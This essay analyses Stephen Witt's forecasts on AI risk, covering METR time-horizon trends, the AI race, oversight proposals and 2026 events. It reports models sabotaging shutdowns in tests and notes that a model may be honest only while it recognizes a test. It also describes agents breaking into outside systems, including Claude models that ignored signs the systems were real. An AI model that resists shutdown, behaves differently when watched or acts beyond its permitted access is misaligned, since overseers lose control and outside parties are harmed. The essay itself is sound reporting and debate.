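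Witt would have done better to claim only that the shutdown scenario is possible and that nobody has ruled it out. His evidence is good enough to support that claim, which is enough to worry anyone who agrees with Bengio that even a 1 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, a view reported by Fortune.

### Was Witt's forecast right?

Witt made two testable predictions based on METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. He expected the best models to handle some eight-hour tasks by October 2026, and the time horizon to reach 40 hours, a standard working week, in late 2027 or early 2028. Von Arx thought an AI that could consistently do a week's work might start out like an intern and soon begin to improve itself.

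AI probably passed the first mark about seven months early. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. She did not take the number literally. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in METR's collection of tasks. METR (2026) had explained in February that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

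METR has since added much longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, AI would reach Witt's 40-hour working week after a little over half a doubling, or about two months. That would be late January 2027, roughly a year ahead of his dates.

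Chris Painter, a policy director at METR, told Witt that recent models were doubling their time horizons every four months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, time horizons would reach 40 hours around the end of 2026. Witt quoted Painter in the essay but based his own prediction on the slower trend, which gave a worse forecast.

The new tasks make the comparison less exact, because GPT-5's two hours and Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours were measured on different sets of tasks. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put the November figure anywhere from about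 12 to 62 hours. Even starting from 12 hours, the time horizon would reach 40 hours by summer 2027 at the current pace, still ahead of Witt's forecast.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But GPT-5 was already past the 30-minute mark, so the finding does little to discount progress since Witt wrote.

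A more important doubt is whether test results carry over to real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with estimates that convert models' general test scores into METR time horizons. He calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticizing extrapolations, not METR's direct measurements, but Witt's months-long project is also an extrapolation.

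If the November pace holds, the time horizon will reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, around September 2027. That is within the one to three years Witt gave for his scenario. An AI with that horizon would still complete only half of the test tasks of that length, which are mostly software tasks, and nobody would be trying to shut it down.

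## Why does Witt think the AI race will not slow, and what do Huang and others reply?

Witt thinks AI companies and governments are trapped because each fears that a rival will win if it slows down. Jensen Huang thinks they should keep going because he sees AI as a useful tool and the predicted disasters as science fiction. Events in 2026 partly contradicted Witt's view, as several leading executives called for a slowdown and OpenAI held back a model, but AI kept improving quickly.

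### Two races

One race is commercial. In his essay, Witt counted five leading American labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta) and compared their fight for chips, programmers and electricity to the nineteenth-century railroad wars. He expects one company to win most of the market, as Google did in search after AltaVista, Lycos and Excite. Nvidia has a near-monopoly on AI hardware and is worth more than any other company, so he reasons that a lab with 90 percent of AI software would probably be worth even more. In *Will NVIDIA Save or Ruin the World?*, he called such dominance "probably the single greatest prize in the history of capitalism".

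With that much at stake, a lab that stops for six months of safety work might lose everything. Witt again cites Google, whose researchers developed the Transformer in 2017 but whose managers were slow to bring it to market.

His two examples don't fit together well. Google came late to search and still won, so a company can win without being first. Witt also noted that the leading labs' models scored similarly in METR's tests. If customers can switch between several good models, the market may never have a single winner, and a lab that delayed would lose some sales but survive. Executives will still race if they believe one company will win the market, whether or not they are right. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Witt that the possible profits sometimes lead to "corner-cutting".

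The other race is between the United States and China. Witt wrote that American security officials are terrified of losing ground and have lobbied hard against laws that would hold AI back. He told Oz Woloshyn, his TechStuff interviewer, that lawmakers are basically right to think regulation would let China pull ahead.

Witt considers the lack of regulation dangerous but also accepts the main argument against it. He may have conceded too much, because some safety rules would put the United States at little or no disadvantage in a race with China. A law that made labs guard their model weights against theft, for example, would probably help it stay ahead.

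Witt told Woloshyn he could not see how the race would stop before a big accident.

### Inspectors, honest machines and insurance

A month earlier, Witt had described in the essay several possible remedies suggested by people he interviewed. Chris Painter of METR wanted every AI model to meet a minimum standard of truthfulness. He also wondered about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors uranium enrichment worldwide. Its auditors would examine a lab's research models during development. METR, by contrast, got access to GPT-5 only about a month before its release, which left little time to change anything. Painter said such a system would need an agreement between the United States and China, and admitted it was "very far-fetched".

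The comparison with uranium is only partly apt. Inspectors would have something to look for in both cases, since enrichment takes large plants and training a leading AI takes huge data centers. But a thief can copy a finished model, which is impossible with uranium, so an agency could probably check how labs train their models much more easily than it could check who has them. A truthfulness standard has another weakness, because a model that recognizes a test may be honest only during the test.

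Yoshua Bengio proposes a technical solution. The filters that restrain today's models are much weaker than the models themselves, which he called "a recipe for accidents". He would first build a powerful and completely honest AI, or more likely several that check one another, and make all other AI agents submit to them. Developers would have to confirm that the supervisor was honest, which they can't yet do reliably with the models it would supervise. They would also have to keep up with the race, because the supervisor must be at least as capable as those models. Bengio told Witt in July 2025 that his nightmares had stopped since he began working on the problem, although AI had not become any safer.

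Insurance was the only one of these remedies already available. Rune Kvist's company measures how often an AI system fails, then sells a policy against disasters such as someone tricking a customer service bot into offering a million refunds. This needs no treaty and could make carelessness expensive. Ralph Nader said on his program that scientists are amateurs at assessing risk, whereas insurers do it for a living. But insurers rely on records of past losses, and Kvist would have none for one risk he hopes to cover someday, that researchers accidentally create a virus with AI. A bad pandemic could also bankrupt any insurer.

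### Witt's hopes for AI

When Woloshyn tried to end the interview after they discussed the big accident, Witt added that his own experience of AI had been mostly good. He said he found it extremely useful for fact-checking his *New Yorker* work. A few years earlier it made too many things up, but it had become much better than Google at finding sources and saved him a lot of time.

He had been enthusiastic in the spring too. According to WNYC Studios' transcript, he asked an AI to explain a microchip's clock cycle as if he were 12 years old, and could not improve on its answer. He also imagined nonfiction books that an AI would rewrite for each reader, with more engineering for an engineer and less for a student. But when he gave it several paragraphs of his prose and asked for the next one, the result read like Wikipedia.

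Witt's larger hopes are for self-driving cars and, above all, medicine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, believes AI will cure every disease, and Witt said, "Maybe it's true." Witt thinks people could enter an age of prosperity if they can bring AI under control.

Witt added that an AI able to cure every disease could also create new ones, which makes a slowdown harder to judge than his talk of a dangerous race suggests. A pause might give inspectors time to find a dangerous model, but it might also delay treatments, and some patients would die waiting. He did not try to weigh these effects against each other.

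### The Arthur C. Clarke clip

While researching the book, Witt showed Huang a 1964 clip in which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people. Witt sees modern AI as fulfilling that prediction, as Stuff noted in an article about the book. Huang started screaming at him, saying that the clip was stupid, that he had never read Clarke's books and that Witt was wasting his time.

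Witt's two accounts agree about the outburst but differ about what led to it. He told David Remnick in April 2025 that Huang always dismissed his questions about risk and that he "wanted to push him a little". On TechStuff, he said he was trying to get at Huang's imagination. Other people at Nvidia had responded to the clip with beautiful speeches about the future, and he hoped Huang would too.

In the April version, Huang seems to be avoiding a question about danger, while in the November version he sounds more like an engineer who hates guessing. Witt may well have had both motives, but he also told Remnick that Clarke was an optimist. That would make the clip an odd way to challenge someone about risk, so the November version is perhaps a little more convincing. Witt said he didn't know why the clip made Huang so angry.

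### Huang's case for speed

Witt says Huang works from data and engineering principles and refuses to speculate beyond them. Huang thinks of AI as a general-purpose tool like electricity, whose benefits go to whoever uses it most. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said Europe had invented much of the technology of the last industrial revolution, but the United States made better use of it and left Europe behind. He worried that the same could now happen to the United States, where polls showed AI becoming less popular.

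He also said he was surprised by how much influence "doomers" had in Washington. He accepts that some people have genuine concerns, but he objects to stories meant to frighten policymakers who don't understand the technology well. He suspects such stories sometimes help people raise money or get regulations that favor them.

Huang became blunter during 2026. In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and he urged the government not to write rules for situations that had not happened, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's CEO Is Telling America To Stop Fearing AI* (2026). In September he told AI companies to "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes *The Guardian*. He said new regulations were unnecessary because companies could wait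 to release a product until they knew it was safe.

Huang is right that a frightening story is a poor basis for a law. Regulators need to know which failure they are trying to prevent and roughly how likely it is, and Witt never gave a probability for his scenario. But Huang's rule of waiting for evidence works badly if the first failure could kill millions of people. Engineers already plan for disasters they haven't seen when they build dams to survive floods larger than any on record.

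The comparison with electricity also supports Witt's argument more than Huang seems to realize. Electricity became safe partly through wiring codes, inspections and pressure from fire insurers, which are much like the remedies in Witt's essay.

Huang does not always avoid speculation. Witt told Remnick that Huang expected AI to be operating robots in the real world within five to ten years. On Machines Like Us, Witt reported Huang's belief that superintelligence carries "zero risk", which is also a very confident forecast. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Man Behind the World’s Most Coveted Microchip* (2025) called that finding shocking.

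Huang's position on jobs is less clear. Witt seemed to tell Remnick that Huang welcomed the end of almost all human labor, and Prometheus Root's notes on the book quote Huang as saying that AI "will come for the fiction writers first". In the Axios interview, however, Huang dismissed the claim that AI would destroy half of American jobs. Either Huang changed his mind or Witt made him sound more extreme than he was.

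A slowdown would also hurt Nvidia's sales, which is a reason to check Huang's reasoning carefully but does not make it wrong. Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that the board had unanimously reinstated him less than two weeks later.

### Hinton and the critics

Geoffrey Hinton told Joshua Rothman in The New Yorker's *It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence* that people need to constrain AI so that it can't escape human control, but that he isn't sure they can. Judging by the title, Hinton agrees with Huang that nobody is going to stop the technology. They disagree about whether AI will remain a tool. Electricity has no goals and does not resist being switched off. If AI systems stay like that, Huang's comparison of AI to electricity is a good one, but some models have already sabotaged shutdowns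 in tests.

In Witt's book, Huang suggests that Hinton may be trying to draw attention to his own work. This does not answer Hinton's argument, and someone could just as easily say that Huang plays down the risks to sell chips.

Yann LeCun, who worked with Bengio on neural networks and used to run AI research at Meta, is closer to Huang's view. He has called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence" and considers talk of extinction ridiculous. In September 2026 he joked that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had thought GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release openly in 2019. That fear looks silly now, but LeCun's joke is mainly a reason to distrust Amodei, because a false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence about much stronger ones.

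Leonard Tang, who breaks through AI filters for a living, told Witt he wasn't worried about runaway superintelligence. He was more concerned that AI is "sometimes too dumb to understand what it's doing". That is still a reason to worry, because an agent with access to real systems can do a lot of damage by mistake.

A Fox News media columnist also mocked the essay, complaining that readers would remember the scientist who can't sleep and forget the one who expects prosperity. The criticism is fair, since LeCun gets one paragraph while Bengio appears throughout. The columnist added that society had adapted to cars, radio and the internet, but then compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, so the column is hardly a rebuttal. Witt answered skeptics in the essay by writing that he had hoped to find his fears ridiculous but became more worried as he looked at test results.

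Timnit Gebru, who used to help lead Google's AI ethics team, thinks AI companies encourage fears of extinction to avoid discussing harms such as autonomous weapons, according to Slashdot. Witt's essay also emphasizes extinction over such harms, though he doesn't share that motive.

### Did anyone slow down in 2026?

Witt told Woloshyn that nobody could slow down "no matter what they say". By September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for a slowdown. Musk's support is especially awkward for Witt, though Musk had changed sides before. Witt's essay used him as an example of how competition defeats caution, because he had signed an open letter calling for a pause and then spent tens of billions of dollars on his own AI.

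Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among democratic countries and, eventually, wider global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and promised to discuss the rest with the industry. That commitment is close to the access Painter wanted for auditors, and Anthropic made it without a treaty. The investor Michael Burry called the campaign self-serving and argued that warnings of danger work as hype before companies go public.

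Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. This contradicts Witt's claim if he meant it literally, since a leading lab gave up a launch and stayed in business. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by METR's measurements AI was still improving faster than Witt had forecast, so shelving one model evidently did not slow the race much.

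Witt was more accurate about China. In September, President Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference. Over speakerphone, Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China.

The closest events to the big accident Witt describes were a series of break-ins. OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, which Altman called a "wake-up call" for the industry. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and continued. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they were doing, so these cases resemble Tang's fear of an AI that doesn't understand what it is doing more than Witt's fear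 of one that is fighting to survive.

Witt expected an accident big enough to change people's minds, and none of these incidents was that accident. Neither Trump nor Huang changed his position. But executives such as Altman took the danger more seriously after much smaller failures than Witt thought they would need. Huang's advice to hold products back until they are safe also does not prevent harm during testing, which is when Anthropic's models broke into those systems.
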